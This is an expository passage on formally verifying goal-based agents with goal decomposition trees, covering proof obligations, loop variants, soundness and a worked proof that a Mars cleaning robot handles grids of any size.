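Under the second rule, B starts one instant after A ends. In between, another agent may undo what A achieved, unless the result concerns internal variables or the designer has used a lock. After a failure, the agent uses the next instant to check whether N is satisfied anyway. Iter has a similar delay. When an attempt ends, the agent evaluates the parent's condition at the next instant, then either starts another attempt or ends the loop. General rules ensure, among other things, that two subgoals of the same goal are never active at once.

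The signals also distinguish a condition that happens to be true from a goal the agent has finished. In one of the report's examples, a robot has to end up in the second-to-last cell of a row, next to the one at the wall. It moves right until a move fails, which shows that it has reached the wall, and then moves left once. If it starts three cells from the wall, its distances from the wall after each action are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 1. After two moves it is in the right cell, but it does not detect this and continues to the wall. The signal that its goal is satisfied comes only after the failed move and the step back.

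These rules apply to every well-formed tree, whether or not anyone has proved it correct. For a faulty tree, they describe exactly how the agent will misbehave.

### From the tree to a program

Since the rules fix what happens at each step, software can turn a tree into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads signals and produces signals and actions. For the goal of moving one cell to the right, the automaton waits for the start signal, saves the current position and performs the move. It then compares the new position with the saved one, enters a success or failure state, and sends the corresponding signal to the parent goal.

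Each operator has a pattern for combining the automata of its subgoals. For SeqAnd, the success state of the first automaton becomes the start state of the second, and the failure states of both lead to a state that checks the parent's condition. For Iter, every attempt at the subgoal is followed by a checking state that links back to the subgoal's start. A lazy goal has an extra test at the beginning.

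The number of states in such an automaton depends on the tree and not on the grid, because the agent's position and the garbage are represented by variables outside the automaton. In the transition systems used in model checking, by contrast, every combination of values is a separate state. Earlier methods for translating temporal logic into automata generally assumed a finite number of world states and a system that does not interact with its surroundings, as Flouret and colleagues point out, but neither assumption holds for these agents.

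A program called GdtEditor translates a tree into Java code, which avoids the errors of hand coding provided the translator is correct. Somebody still has to implement the actions and the locks. One can also generate the automaton without any proof and give it to a model checker. This may help when no suitable prover is available, but only for fixed grids.

### What the model took from earlier methods

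Several parts of the model come from earlier work. The B method, a general method for developing verified software, supplied the principle of generating proof obligations and then deriving a program from a proved specification. The agent language GOAL describes agents by their goal states, and 3APL, another agent language, describes actions by preconditions and postconditions. The prime notation comes from TLA, Leslie Lamport's temporal logic of actions.

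Mermet and colleagues used AgentSpeak mainly as a comparison. The body of an AgentSpeak plan can list subgoals, much like a decomposition. However, an AgentSpeak goal has no formula defining when the agent has achieved it, and code in another language defines actions such as next(slot). Mermet and colleagues counted 30 nodes in their tree for r1 and nine plans in the AgentSpeak version. The tree has 13 nodes without the details that the AgentSpeak version leaves to other code.

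The difference from GOAL matters more for grids of any size. The version of GOAL that Mermet and colleagues discuss uses propositional logic. This logic has no quantifiers, so any statement about all cells is tied to one grid size, as in AJPF's property language. Goal decomposition trees allow predicate logic, in which a single formula can express that every cell between xmin and xmax is clean, but no algorithm can decide all formulas of this kind.

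Mermet and colleagues consider three features of their model new: the treatment of actions with uncertain outcomes, the ability to add operators, and proofs that deal with each decomposition separately. To add an operator, a designer must supply its temporal rules, automaton pattern and proof rules, and show that they agree. Because the proofs are separate, a designer can change how r1 moves to the next cell without proving again that it delivers garbage correctly, as long as the move's satisfaction condition stays the same.

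## Proof schemas that turn a goal tree into formulas to prove

Suppose a goal N has two subgoals, A and B, which the agent must achieve in that order. Proving this decomposition correct means showing that achieving A and then B achieves N. The proof uses only the satisfaction conditions of A and B, so it is the same whether A is a single action or the root of a subtree with fifty goals. Other proofs, lower in the tree, show that the agent achieves A.

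A proof schema produces the proof obligations for one such argument by combining the formulas of a goal and its subgoals through substitution, which software can do. Mermet and colleagues published one set of schemas in 2007 and a revised set in 2008, which differs mainly in how it treats variables that other agents can change.

In the formulas below, v stands for the values of all variables when the agent starts on a goal, and v′ for their values when it finishes.

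- I(v) is the invariant of the agent and its environment.
- C(N; v) is the context of N.
- SC(N; v, v′) is the satisfaction condition of N.
- GPF(N; v, v′) is the guaranteed property on failure of N.

If a condition describes only the final state, SC(N; v, v′) is that condition written with primed variables, so x = 5 becomes x′ = 5. Every obligation is an implication that must be true for all values of its variables, including any grid bounds that appear in it.

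### Passing contexts down the tree

Software derives the contexts from the tree's precondition and triggering context and from the satisfaction conditions of its goals.

| Goal | What the agent can rely on when it starts |
|---|---|
| Root | The precondition and the triggering context |
| First subgoal of SeqAnd | The context of the parent |
| Second subgoal of SeqAnd | What the first subgoal's satisfaction condition implies about internal variables |
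| Subgoal of Case | The context of the parent and the condition of the branch |
| Subgoal of Iter | The context of the parent on the first attempt; on later attempts, that the parent goal is still unsatisfied |

Because environment variables may change between the two subgoals of SeqAnd, the schema uses *projection* to discard what the first subgoal established about them. Projecting a formula onto some of its variables keeps everything the formula implies about those variables and drops the rest. In logical terms, it prefixes the formula with "there exists" for every other variable. For example, if x and y are whole numbers, projecting x < y ∧ x > 3 onto x gives x > 3, and projecting it onto y gives y > 4. Deleting every part that mentions x would be simpler but would lose the fact that y > 4. Exact projections can be hard to compute, so software may use a weaker formula instead.

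Mermet and colleagues illustrate the rule in the 2008 report with an agent that wants to meet another agent if it is nearby. The first subgoal is to locate the other agent. If it succeeds, the variable *around* is true and the estimated position equals the other agent's actual position. The second subgoal is to go to the estimated position. Its context includes *around*, an internal variable, but not the equality, since the other agent may have moved away, so the parent goal guarantees only that the agent reaches the estimated position.

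The initial check of a lazy goal loses information in the same way. After the check, the context contains only the fact that the goal is unsatisfied and the part of the earlier context that concerns internal variables. The schemas for non-lazy goals then apply with this weaker context.

Using a context weaker than the exact one is always safe, because an obligation that follows from weaker assumptions also follows from stronger ones. But the prover may then fail to prove an obligation that would have been easy to prove from the exact context.

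### Initialisation and actions

When the designer creates the agent, an initialisation clause gives its internal variables their first values. These values must make the tree's precondition and the agent's invariant true. If the agent runs its tree repeatedly, the end of one run must also prepare the next:

- I(v) ∧ SC(root; v, v′) ∧ I(v′) ⇒ precondition(v′)

For r2, the satisfaction condition of the main goal is that it is holding nothing and its cell is clean, which implies the precondition.

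At the leaves of the tree, where an action achieves the goal, the schema connects the action's formulas to the goal's. For a non-lazy leaf N there are four obligations:

- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ⇒ precondition(v)
- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ∧ postcondition(v, v′) ⇒ SC(N; v, v′)
- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ∧ gpf(v, v′) ⇒ GPF(N; v, v′)
- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ∧ (postcondition(v, v′) ∨ gpf(v, v′)) ⇒ I(v′)

Here gpf is the action's own guaranteed property on failure. The obligations mean that the agent may attempt the action, success achieves the goal, failure leaves the goal's GPF true, and the invariant holds either way. If the action always succeeds, the third obligation is unnecessary.

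In one of the report's examples, an agent has to push a load to a target. The load weighs w, and its distance from the target is d. The environment's invariant is w < 50, and the context of the goal includes d < 45. The action *push* requires w < 100 and moves the load up to 100 − w units closer. (The report prints 100 + w, which contradicts its explanation that lighter loads go further.) The first two obligations are:

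- w < 50 ∧ d < 45 ⇒ w < 100
- w < 50 ∧ d < 45 ∧ d′ = max(d − (100 − w), 0) ⇒ d′ = 0

Both obligations are true. A load lighter than 50 moves by more than 50 units if it has that far to go, and this one has less than 45. Without the invariant, the load might weigh 90 and move only 10 units. If the goal were lazy and other agents could move the load, one of them could drag it away during the check. The context d < 45 would then be lost, and the second obligation would fail.

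Once the tree is complete, only the leaves need the obligation about the invariant, because the operators decide what the agent does next but do not change any variables. The designer can also declare *stable properties*, which may start out false but must remain true once they become true. Again, only the leaves need an obligation, which is that each leaf must preserve these properties. The other schemas may then use them as assumptions.

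### Three instants in a sequence

A SeqAnd decomposition involves values at three instants: v when N and A start, vₘ when B starts, and v′ when B and N end. Let ⟨…⟩ mean that the schema has projected a formula so as to forget environment variables at the later of its two instants. The obligation for a non-lazy goal N is:

- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ∧ ⟨SC(A; v, vₘ)⟩ ∧ SC(B; vₘ, v′) ⇒ SC(N; v, v′)

The 2007 paper gives a numerical example. The variable x is internal and takes values 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subgoal A is to increase x by one, subgoal B is to double it, and N is to reach x′ = 2x + 2. The schema produces:

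- xₘ = x + 1 ∧ x′ = 2xₘ ⇒ x′ = 2x + 2

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x′ = 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2, so the obligation is true. If x starts at 3, it becomes 4 and then 8. The proof covers every starting value because x is a symbol throughout.

Now suppose that x is an environment variable, such as a counter shared by several agents. The projection removes xₘ = x + 1, since another agent may change the counter after A has ended. The obligation becomes:

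- x′ = 2xₘ ⇒ x′ = 2x + 2

This is false. With x = 3, xₘ = 10 and x′ = 20, the left side is true but the right side requires x′ = 8. These values describe a possible run, in which the agent raises the counter from 3 to 4, another agent sets it to 10, and the first agent doubles it to 20. Both subgoals succeed, yet N fails. Without the projection, the proof would succeed for an incorrect agent.

The designer can repair the decomposition by replacing SeqAnd with SyncSeqAnd and locking x. SyncSeqAnd's schema is the same as SeqAnd's, except that the projection keeps locked variables as well as internal ones. The obligation then includes the assumption xₘ = x + 1 again, so the original proof works. No lock is needed before A or after B, because N starts at the same instant as A and ends at the same instant as a successful B.

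Locked variables also remain in the context of B. This can matter even when the parent's obligation doesn't need the lock. When r1 delivers garbage, it waits for r2's cell to be empty, then drops its piece there. The satisfaction condition for dropping is enough to prove the parent goal. But dropping has the precondition that the cell is empty, and r1 can rely on this only if the cell stays locked after the wait.

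### Choosing between subgoals

For a goal N that uses Case, the agent needs a branch it can take, and each branch must lead to N. Mermet, Saval and colleagues (2006), in *GDTs and proofs for Robots on Mars*, write this as three obligations. With conditions p and q for subgoals A and B, they are:

- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ⇒ p(v) ∨ q(v)
- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ∧ p(v) ∧ SC(A; v, v′) ⇒ SC(N; v, v′)
- I(v) ∧ C(N; v) ∧ q(v) ∧ SC(B; v, v′) ⇒ SC(N; v, v′)

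In the tree for reaching a cell, the context of *move* is that x ≠ xt or y ≠ yt, which gives the first obligation. In the horizontal branch, the agent reduces dx by one and leaves dy unchanged, so the distance d = dx + dy falls by one. The vertical branch is the same with dx and dy swapped. When both conditions are true, the proof does not depend on which branch the agent takes, because both branches have proofs.

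### Three obligations for a loop

For an Iter goal N with subgoal A, the designer supplies a variant V with a lowest value V₀. The 2007 schema uses two further abbreviations. K(v) is what the agent knows when an attempt starts, namely the invariant together with the context of N or of A. E(v, v′) is the outcome of the attempt, which is SC(A; v, v′) if it succeeds and GPF(A; v, v′) if it fails. When N's satisfaction condition describes only the final state, the three obligations are:

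- **Lowest value:** K(v) ∧ SC(A; v, v′) ∧ V(v′) = V₀ ⇒ SC(N; v′)
- **Context:** K(v) ∧ E(v, v′) ∧ ¬SC(N; v′) ⇒ C(A; v′)
- **Fall:** K(v) ∧ E(v, v′) ∧ ¬SC(N; v′) ⇒ V(v′) < V(v)

The context obligation can reveal a fault even when every attempt makes progress. Suppose a robot collects ore until it has collected a certain weight, and its subgoal of picking up a piece assumes an empty gripper. If each attempt ended with the piece still in the gripper, the missing weight would fall as it should, but the second attempt would start in a state that the proof of the subgoal doesn't cover, so the context obligation would fail.

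Without the fall obligation, a loop could go on forever. The obligation also covers failed attempts, so the designer has to find a quantity that falls even when an attempt fails. The proof for r1's gripper uses the number of attempts left.

The lowest-value obligation ensures that the agent has achieved the goal by the time the variant reaches its lowest value, V₀. It is redundant in the 2007 version, because the fall obligation already requires a smaller value after every attempt that leaves N unsatisfied, and no value is smaller than V₀. The 2008 version requires a fall only while the variant is above V₀, so the lowest-value obligation is essential. For example, if the variant is the horizontal distance to the target and the agent walks to the target's column and then stands still, the distance falls at each step until it is zero, after which the 2008 rule does not require it to fall. Only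 the lowest-value obligation fails, because being in the right column does not imply being at the target.

The 2008 report also corrects the treatment of environment variables. Suppose the parent goal is that a door is closed, and the subgoal is to close it, which always succeeds. All three 2007 obligations are trivially true, since no attempt ends with the door open. But under the 2008 report's timing rules, the agent checks the parent goal one instant after the attempt. If the wind opens the door before each check, the agent will keep closing it forever. The 2008 schema projects the outcome of every attempt, which drops the fact that the door was closed. The lowest-value obligation then correctly can't be proved.

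The 2008 version drops the context obligation. For the start of each later attempt, software instead assumes only the facts in the table of contexts, so the proofs for A must rely on less information. The schema again compares three instants, now the start of the loop, the start of the latest attempt and the end of that attempt, so N's satisfaction condition can refer to values from before the loop. The first attempt has one fall obligation, and all later attempts share another.

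### Why one proof covers every size

The loop obligations are the steps of a proof by induction over the variant. The claim is that whenever an attempt starts with variant value k, the loop ends with N satisfied. The induction hypothesis is that the claim is true for all values below k. If the attempt satisfies N, the loop ends. Otherwise, the next attempt starts in a suitable context with a smaller value, so the loop ends with N satisfied by the induction hypothesis. Since the values cannot decrease forever, the claim is true for every k.

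For the tree that reaches a target cell, the variant is dx + dy and its lowest value is 0. When it is 0, x = xt and y = yt, so the agent is at the target. Each successful *move* reduces the variant, because that is the satisfaction condition of *move*. The loop takes at most eight passes on a 5 × 5 grid and at most 1,998 on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, but the proof obligations are the same.

Not counting those for initialisation and invariants, this tree has ten obligations: two for each of its two actions, three for Case and three for Iter. A larger grid adds no goals to the tree, so it adds no obligations. A model checker has to follow the agent through every pass, whereas the proof only has to cover one arbitrary pass, and induction extends the result to any number of passes.

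The environment's size can still appear in a proof. If an agent must visit every cell of a grid, for example, the variant can be the number of cells it has not yet visited. The proof must show that this number falls on each pass. The grid's bounds remain symbols, so the proof doesn't require calculating the number for a particular grid.

### Why true obligations guarantee correct behaviour

Mermet and colleagues prove the schemas sound against the timing rules. According to the soundness theorem in the 2008 report, if all of a tree's obligations are true, the agent achieves every necessarily satisfiable goal it carries out. For any other goal, it either achieves the satisfaction condition or leaves the GPF true.

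The proof starts from the actions and works up the goal tree. In the model, every action is assumed to end and to do what its postcondition or GPF states. For a leaf, the first obligation shows that the agent respects the action's precondition, and the next two show that the action's result carries over to the goal. The rest of the proof shows that each operator preserves correctness.

For SeqAnd, the proof follows one run:

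1. N starts, and A starts at the same instant. The invariant and the context of N are true.
2. A ends successfully, so its satisfaction condition is true between these two instants.
3. B starts one instant later. None of the agent's actions takes place in between, so its internal variables are unchanged, and the projected condition ⟨SC(A; v, vₘ)⟩ is true.
4. B ends successfully, so SC(B; vₘ, v′) is true. N ends at the same instant.
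5. All the assumptions of the obligation are now true for v, vₘ and v′, so SC(N; v, v′) is true as well.

The theorem needs the projection in the third step. Without it, the formula could still contain facts about environment variables, which might not be true when B starts. N always ends if A and B do, because the timing rules cover every combination of success and failure.

An Iter loop must end because its variant falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. The variant keeps its value between passes because the schema requires it to be an internal variable. The loop ends at the latest when the variant reaches its lowest value. At that point, the projected result of the last attempt still holds when the agent checks N, and the lowest-value obligation implies that N is satisfied. No rule ends an Iter loop in failure, so a loop that ends has succeeded.

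This argument requires that no sequence fall forever. The text around the report's formal definition of a variant states this requirement, but the definition itself requires only that every falling sequence have the same lower bound. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on has the lower bound 0 but falls forever.

Mermet and colleagues write out the soundness proofs for actions, SeqAnd, Iter and lazy goals in the 2009 companion paper. They also list timing rules for SeqOr, Case and And but do not prove them sound. The 2007 paper says that its schemas are proved correct but does not include the proofs.

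The missing proof matters for Case because under the companion's rules the agent spends one instant testing the conditions before it starts on a subgoal, but the 2006 obligations treat the start of N and the start of the subgoal as the same instant. Suppose N and both of its subgoals are each meant to increase an environment variable x by one. The obligations are trivially true. But if another agent changes x during the test, the subgoal increases the new value by one, and N fails. The problem does not arise if N's context and satisfaction condition involve only internal variables and constants, as they do wherever the cleaning robots' trees use Case.

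### Correct agents that the schemas cannot verify

The theorem works in only one direction, so an agent may always achieve its goal even though some of its obligations are false or impossible to prove.

One reason is that a schema includes only some of the facts that are true during a run. Suppose a robot goes to a load and then records the load's weight w in an internal variable m. The environment's invariant is again w < 50, and the parent goal is to record a weight below 50. The robot can't fail, since the invariant is true at every instant. But the SeqAnd schema includes the invariant only at the start of the parent goal. Its assumptions are that w < 50 at the start and that m′ = wₘ, where wₘ is the weight when the robot records it. Neither assumption relates w to wₘ, so m′ < 50 does not follow.

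The designer can solve this by adding m′ < 50 to the satisfaction condition of the second subgoal. The schema for actions includes the invariant at the start of the action, so the stronger condition is provable there, and the parent's proof can then use it. So when a proof fails, the designer must work out whether the agent is faulty or whether some goal is missing a fact that would help the proof.

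A satisfaction condition may also leave out what an action does not change. In the example of the two agents, walking to the estimated position has no effect on *around*, but its satisfaction condition doesn't mention this. The 2008 report points out that one could safely add *around′ = aroundₘ* to the assumptions. Mermet and colleagues often used this kind of fact in the 2006 proof, arguing that a variable keeps its value because it occurs nowhere in a subtree. But this argument depends on what the subtree contains. If a designer later adds an action that changes the variable, the parent's proof may fail even though the subtree's satisfaction condition is the same. Writing the unchanged variables into the satisfaction condition keeps the two proofs separate.

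These schemas cannot handle agents whose success depends on chance. If a robot's gripper succeeds half the time, independently of earlier attempts, a robot that keeps trying will succeed with probability 1. But there is no limit on the number of misses, so the designer cannot find a variant that decreases after every miss. Déhais, Mermet and Bonnet (2024), in *Vérification formelle de propriétés de vivacité pour des systèmes multi-agents probabilistes*, address liveness properties of probabilistic systems, still using goal decomposition trees and first-order proof obligations. *A new proof system to verify GDT agents* revises the schemas for non-probabilistic systems so that more proofs succeed.

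### Changing and reusing parts of a tree

When a proof fails, the failed obligation belongs to one goal, so the designer knows where to look. In an early version of r2's tree, the precondition did not require r2 to be holding nothing. The proof failed at the action that picks up garbage, because r2 might already have been holding a piece. Mermet and colleagues added this requirement to the precondition, and then had to change the initialisation clause so that r2 starts out holding nothing.

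If a designer replaces the subtree of A but keeps A's satisfaction condition and GPF, only the new subtree needs proofs, provided that the parent's proof does not rely on unstated facts about variables that A does not change. If A's satisfaction condition changes, the decomposition of its parent needs a new proof too. In a SeqAnd, the change also affects the context of the next subgoal, and through it the contexts further down. If the new condition is stronger than the old one, the next subgoal's context is at least as strong as before, so its existing proofs remain valid.

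For the same reason, a designer can prove the upper part of a tree before the lower part exists. Mermet and colleagues did this with r1's move to the next cell, then later filled in that goal's subtree and proved that it achieves the satisfaction condition. An unfinished goal has no actions below it to check, so its satisfaction condition must also be strong enough to prove that the invariant still holds. The 2007 SeqAnd schema therefore also requires a proof that the invariant holds at the end.

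A designer may also want to reuse a subtree. In the 2006 proof, r1's walk to r2 and its walk back are separate subtrees with the same structure, and the proof for the second refers to the first with the variable names exchanged. The 2008 report formalises this reuse with *parameterised goal decomposition trees*. The parameters are placeholders for variables, such as the coordinates of a destination, and not the size of the environment.

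The designer verifies such a tree once, with its own context, satisfaction condition and invariant. To use it as part of another tree, at a goal N, one replaces each placeholder with a variable of the agent or the environment and proves that:

- the context of N implies the context of the parameterised tree;
- the satisfaction condition of the parameterised tree implies that of N;
- the GPF of the parameterised tree implies that of N, if the tree can fail;
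- both trees' invariants and stable properties survive.

These are almost the same obligations as for an action. The subtree's precondition is its context, and its postcondition is its satisfaction condition. For a subtree that walks to a given cell, the original proof therefore includes the induction over the distance, so it does not have to be repeated for either of r1's walks.

A placeholder for an internal variable can only be replaced by an internal variable, because the original proof may depend on nobody else changing it. A placeholder for an environment variable can be replaced by either kind, since a proof that allows the value to change at any time also covers a value that stays the same.

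## A worked proof for grids of any size: two cleaning robots

A proof about a complete agent has to connect many goals. In 2006, Mermet and colleagues wrote such a proof for the two cleaning robots that Bordini and colleagues had model checked on a 5 × 5 grid. Robot r1 searches the grid and carries each piece of garbage it finds to r2, which burns it. The proof shows that r1 eventually deals with every cell except r2's, for any grid size and any placement of the garbage.

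### Decisions that the AgentSpeak version left open

Simon (2008), in *Modélisation, implémentation et vérification d'agents avec les GDT*, reproduces the AgentSpeak programs of both robots. In r1's nine plans, the actions next, pick, drop and moveTowards are only names. A proof can't use an action without a precondition and a postcondition, so Mermet and colleagues had to settle several points that the original version left open:

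- **Amount of garbage:** Each cell contains at most one piece.
- **Gripping:** The limit of three attempts appeared only in the informal description. The AgentSpeak plan repeats pick for as long as r1 believes that there is garbage in its cell, whereas the goal tree counts the attempts.
- **Route:** r1 can move only one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, and its tree spells out the sweep in alternating directions. It may cross r2's cell but doesn't clean it.
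- **End of the grid:** r1 stops when it has dealt with the last cell. Mermet and colleagues also designed a version in which it goes back to the first cell, but they do not present it.
- **Handover:** Because a cell has room for only one piece, r1 waits until r2's cell is empty before it drops the next one.

The AgentSpeak program also gives r1 the initial belief pos(r2, 2, 2), with specific numbers for r2's position. The goal tree instead uses constants x₂ and y₂, whose values are unspecified.

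### The grid and r1's variables

The grid's bounds, xmin, xmax, ymin and ymax, are also constants. G, which records where there is garbage, is again the only environment variable. Let *grid* be the set of cells that r1 has to deal with, which is every cell except r2's.

r1 has these internal variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Initial value |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | r1's position, or *pos* for short | xmin, ymin |
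| xs, ys | The position r1 has saved, so that it can return there | xmin, ymin |
| nbAttempts | How often r1 has tried to grip the current piece | 0 |
| busy | Whether r1 is holding a piece | false |
| *clean* | The set of cells that r1 has cleaned or found clean | empty |

r1's invariant is that its position and its saved position are inside the grid, nbAttempts is between 0 and 3, and *clean* is a subset of *grid*. The actions for moving have no precondition about walls. They require only that the step be +1 or −1, so r1 could walk off the grid if its tree told it to. The proof has to rule this out at every leaf where r1 moves.

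The sweep puts the cells in order. Row y runs to the right if y − ymin is even and to the left if it is odd. One cell comes before another if its row has a smaller y, or if they are in the same row and r1 reaches it first. Let *before*(pos) be the set of cells that come before pos, except r2's cell. For example, suppose a 5 × 5 grid has columns and rows numbered from 1 to 5, and r1 is in column 2 of row 4. It has completed three rows, which is 15 cells, and since row 4 runs to the left, it has also passed columns 5, 4 and 3. So *before*(pos) has 18 cells, or 17 if r2's cell is among those that r1 has passed.

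A run on a small grid shows how the variables change. The grid has three columns and two rows. In (column, row) coordinates, r2 is at (3, 2) and there is garbage at (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Pass | Cell | What r1 does there | Cells of *grid* not yet in *clean* | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | Records it as clean | 4 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | Carries garbage two cells to r2 and returns | 3 | (3, 1) |
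| 3 | (3, 1) | Records it as clean | 2 | (2, 2), by way of r2's cell |
| 4 | (2, 2) | Records it as clean | 1 | (1, 2) |
| 5 | (1, 2) | Carries garbage two cells to r2 and returns | 0 | None |

### The tree

r1's tree has 30 goals. The numbers below are those of the 2006 proof. The left column lists the 17 goals that r1 achieves through subgoals. The other 13 are leaves, which the right column describes.

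| Goal | Operator | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean Mars | Iter | 2 |
| 2. Clean the current cell and go to the next | SeqAnd | 3, then 25 |
| 3. Make sure the current cell is clean | Case | 4 (record it as clean) if there is no garbage, 5 if there is |
| 5. Remove the garbage | SeqAnd | 6, then 10 |
| 6. Pick up the garbage | SyncSeqAnd | 7 (set nbAttempts to 0), then 8 |
| 8. Keep trying to grip it | Iter | 9 (try once) |
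| 10. Get rid of it and come back | SeqAnd | 11, then 21 |
| 11. Save the position and deliver | SeqAnd | 12 (save the position), then 13 |
| 13. Deliver to r2 | SeqAnd | 14, then 18 |
| 14. Go to r2 | Iter | 15 |
| 15. Move one cell closer to r2 | Case | 16 (horizontally) if x ≠ x₂, 17 (vertically) if y ≠ y₂ |
| 18. Hand over the garbage | SyncSeqAnd | 19 (wait for r2's cell to be empty), then 20 (drop) |
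| 21. Go back to the saved position | Iter | 22 |
| 22. Move one cell closer to it | Case | 23 (horizontally) if x ≠ xs, 24 (vertically) if y ≠ ys |
| 25. Go to the next cell other than r2's | Iter | 26 |
| 26. Take one step of the sweep or stop | Case | 27 (stop) in the last cell, 28 elsewhere |
| 28. Take one step of the sweep | Case | 29 (down) at the end of a row, 30 (along the row) elsewhere |

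The tree has five Iter loops. Only goal 9, a single attempt to grip a piece, can fail. All the other goals are necessarily satisfiable, including goal 8 above it, which is an Iter goal.

### The main loop

The satisfaction condition of goal 1 is *clean* = *grid*. r1 achieves it by repeating goal 2, and whenever it starts on goal 2, three facts are true:

- r1 is holding nothing.
- r1 is not in r2's cell.
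- *clean* = *before*(pos).

The third fact is an equation that connects r1's record of its work with its position in the sweep. It doesn't come from the schemas, so somebody had to think of it. It is true at the start because both sets are empty.

The satisfaction condition of goal 2 allows two outcomes. In one, r1 has added pos to *clean* and all three facts are true for its new position. In the other, r1 is holding nothing and *clean* = *grid*. The variant is |grid ∖ clean|, the number of cells that r1 still has to deal with, and its lowest value is 0. The three obligations for Iter are then:

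- **Lowest value:** If the variant is 0, every cell of *grid* is in *clean*. By the invariant, *clean* contains no other cells, so the two sets are equal and r1 has achieved goal 1.
- **Fall:** If the loop has to continue, r1 has just added pos to *clean*. This cell was not in *clean* already, because *before*(pos) does not contain pos. It belongs to *grid*, because r1 did not start the pass in r2's cell. So the variant has fallen by one.
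- **Context:** If the loop has to continue, the three facts are true for the new position, so r1 can start on goal 2 again.

On a 5 × 5 grid, *grid* has 24 cells. Each pass adds exactly one of them to *clean*, so r1 makes 24 passes. On a grid with w columns and h rows, it makes wh − 1 passes.

The proof for goal 2 itself is an ordinary SeqAnd proof. With m again marking the values between the two subgoals, goal 3 ensures that

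- cleanₘ = clean ∪ {pos} and cleanₘ = before(posₘ) ∪ {posₘ}

and goal 25 then moves r1 without changing *clean*, so that

- clean′ = cleanₘ and clean′ = before(pos′)

unless the whole grid is already done. Together these give the satisfaction condition of goal 2. Position and *clean* are internal variables, so nothing gets lost in the projection between the two subgoals.

r1 adds a cell to *clean* at the moment it grips the garbage there. When it grips the last piece, *clean* = *grid* becomes true while r1 is still holding that piece. But Iter checks the condition only after a complete pass, so r1 delivers the garbage and walks back before it finishes. The second outcome of goal 2 requires r1 to be holding nothing for the same reason.

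### The loops inside each pass

| Loop | Variant | Lowest value | Passes on 5 × 5 | Passes on w × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean Mars | Cells of *grid* not yet in *clean* | 0 | 24 | wh − 1 |
| 8. Keep trying to grip | 3 − nbAttempts | 0 | At most 3 | At most 3 |
| 14. Go to r2 | Distance to r2 | 0 | At most 8 | At most w + h − 2 |
| 21. Go back | Distance to the saved position | 0 | At most 8 | At most w + h − 2 |
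| 25. Go to the next cell | 1, 0 or −1, depending on which side of r2's cell r1 is on in the sweep | −1 | At most 2 | At most 2 |

**Gripping.** Every attempt increases nbAttempts by one, so the variant 3 − nbAttempts decreases even when r1 misses. The guaranteed property on failure is that nbAttempts has increased by one but is still less than 3, the garbage is still there, and r1 has not moved, so r1 can try again. If r1 misses twice, the variant goes from 3 to 2 to 1, and the third attempt succeeds because the postcondition of the action pick requires the garbage to be in the gripper once nbAttempts reaches 3. The proof assumes this postcondition from the description of the gripper.

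**Walking.** The distance to r2 is |x − x₂| + |y − y₂|. It is largest when the two robots are in opposite corners, which are four columns and four rows apart on a 5 × 5 grid. The loop works like the one in the small tree for reaching a target cell, with r2 as the target. For the walk back, xs and ys replace x₂ and y₂.

The loop that moves r1 to the next cell usually takes one step, but if the next cell is r2's, r1 has to take a second step to get past it. The loop's variant is 1 while r1's cell comes before r2's in the sweep, 0 when r1 is in r2's cell, and −1 afterwards. Most steps leave the variant unchanged. For example, it stays at 1 while r1 sweeps rows far above r2. This is allowed because the variant has to fall only if the loop continues. The loop continues only when r1 has stepped into r2's cell, which lowers the variant from 1 to 0. The next step lowers it to −1 and takes r1 to a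 cell it has not yet cleaned.

The total number of passes can be large, since every pass of the main loop can contain passes of the other four. On a 5 × 5 grid with r2 in the middle and garbage in all the other cells, r1 makes 24 moves for the sweep and 120 for its trips to r2 and back, and it may need up to 72 attempts to grip. The proof doesn't require these totals. For goal 1, it uses only the fact that goal 2 always ends with its satisfaction condition true, however many steps each trip takes.

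### From "clean Mars" to a single move

Suppose r1 has found a piece of garbage and is on its way to r2. The goals it is working on form a branch of the tree, from the root to a leaf:

1. Goal 1 is to make *clean* equal to *grid*.
2. r1 repeats goal 2, to clean the current cell and go to the next.
3. It first has to achieve goal 3, to make sure that the current cell is clean.
4. There is garbage in the cell, so it takes the branch for goal 5, to remove the garbage.
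5. It has picked up the piece and starts on goal 10, to get rid of it and come back.
6. Goal 11 comes first, to save the position and deliver.
7. Having saved its position, it starts on goal 13, to deliver the piece to r2.
8. Before it can hand over anything, it must achieve goal 14, to be in r2's cell.
9. It repeats goal 15, to move one cell closer to r2.
10. If it is not yet in r2's column, it can choose goal 16, to move one cell horizontally.

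Goal 16 is a leaf. Its context is x ≠ x₂, which comes from the branch condition, and it is satisfied when |x − x₂| has fallen by one and y is unchanged. r1 achieves it with the action moveH(s), where s is −(x − x₂)/|x − x₂|. The fraction is 1 if r1 is to the right of r2 and −1 if it is to the left, so the minus sign makes r1 step towards r2. Since the context is x ≠ x₂, the denominator is not zero.

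Suppose r1 is to the right of r2, so x > x₂. Then s = −1 and x′ = x − 1. The new distance is x − 1 − x₂, which is one less than the old one. For the invariant, r1 must still be on the grid. Since x and x₂ are whole numbers and x > x₂, x′ is at least x₂, which gives

- xmin ≤ x₂ ≤ x′ < x ≤ xmax.

If r1 is to the left of r2, the argument is the same with the directions reversed. This is also the only place on this part of the branch where the proof uses the bounds of the grid. It relies on both robots being between xmin and xmax, whether these are 1 and 5 or 1 and 5,000.

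The other proofs on the branch now combine what the lower goals guarantee:

- For goal 15, a horizontal or vertical move reduces the distance to r2 by one.
- For goal 14, the distance can't keep falling forever, so r1 reaches r2.
- For goal 13, r1 drops its piece there. It is now in r2's cell and holding nothing.
- For goal 11, the saved position is the one where r1 found the garbage.
- For goal 10, r1 walks to the saved position, so pos′ = pos, and *clean* has not changed on the way.
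- For goal 5, r1 had already added pos to *clean* when it gripped the piece. So clean′ = clean ∪ {pos}, pos′ = pos, and r1 is holding nothing.
- For goal 3, this is exactly what the other branch guarantees too, where r1 only records that the cell is clean.

From goal 3 upwards, it no longer matters whether there was any garbage in the cell. The layout affects which branch r1 takes in each cell, but both branches end with the same formula, so one proof covers every layout.

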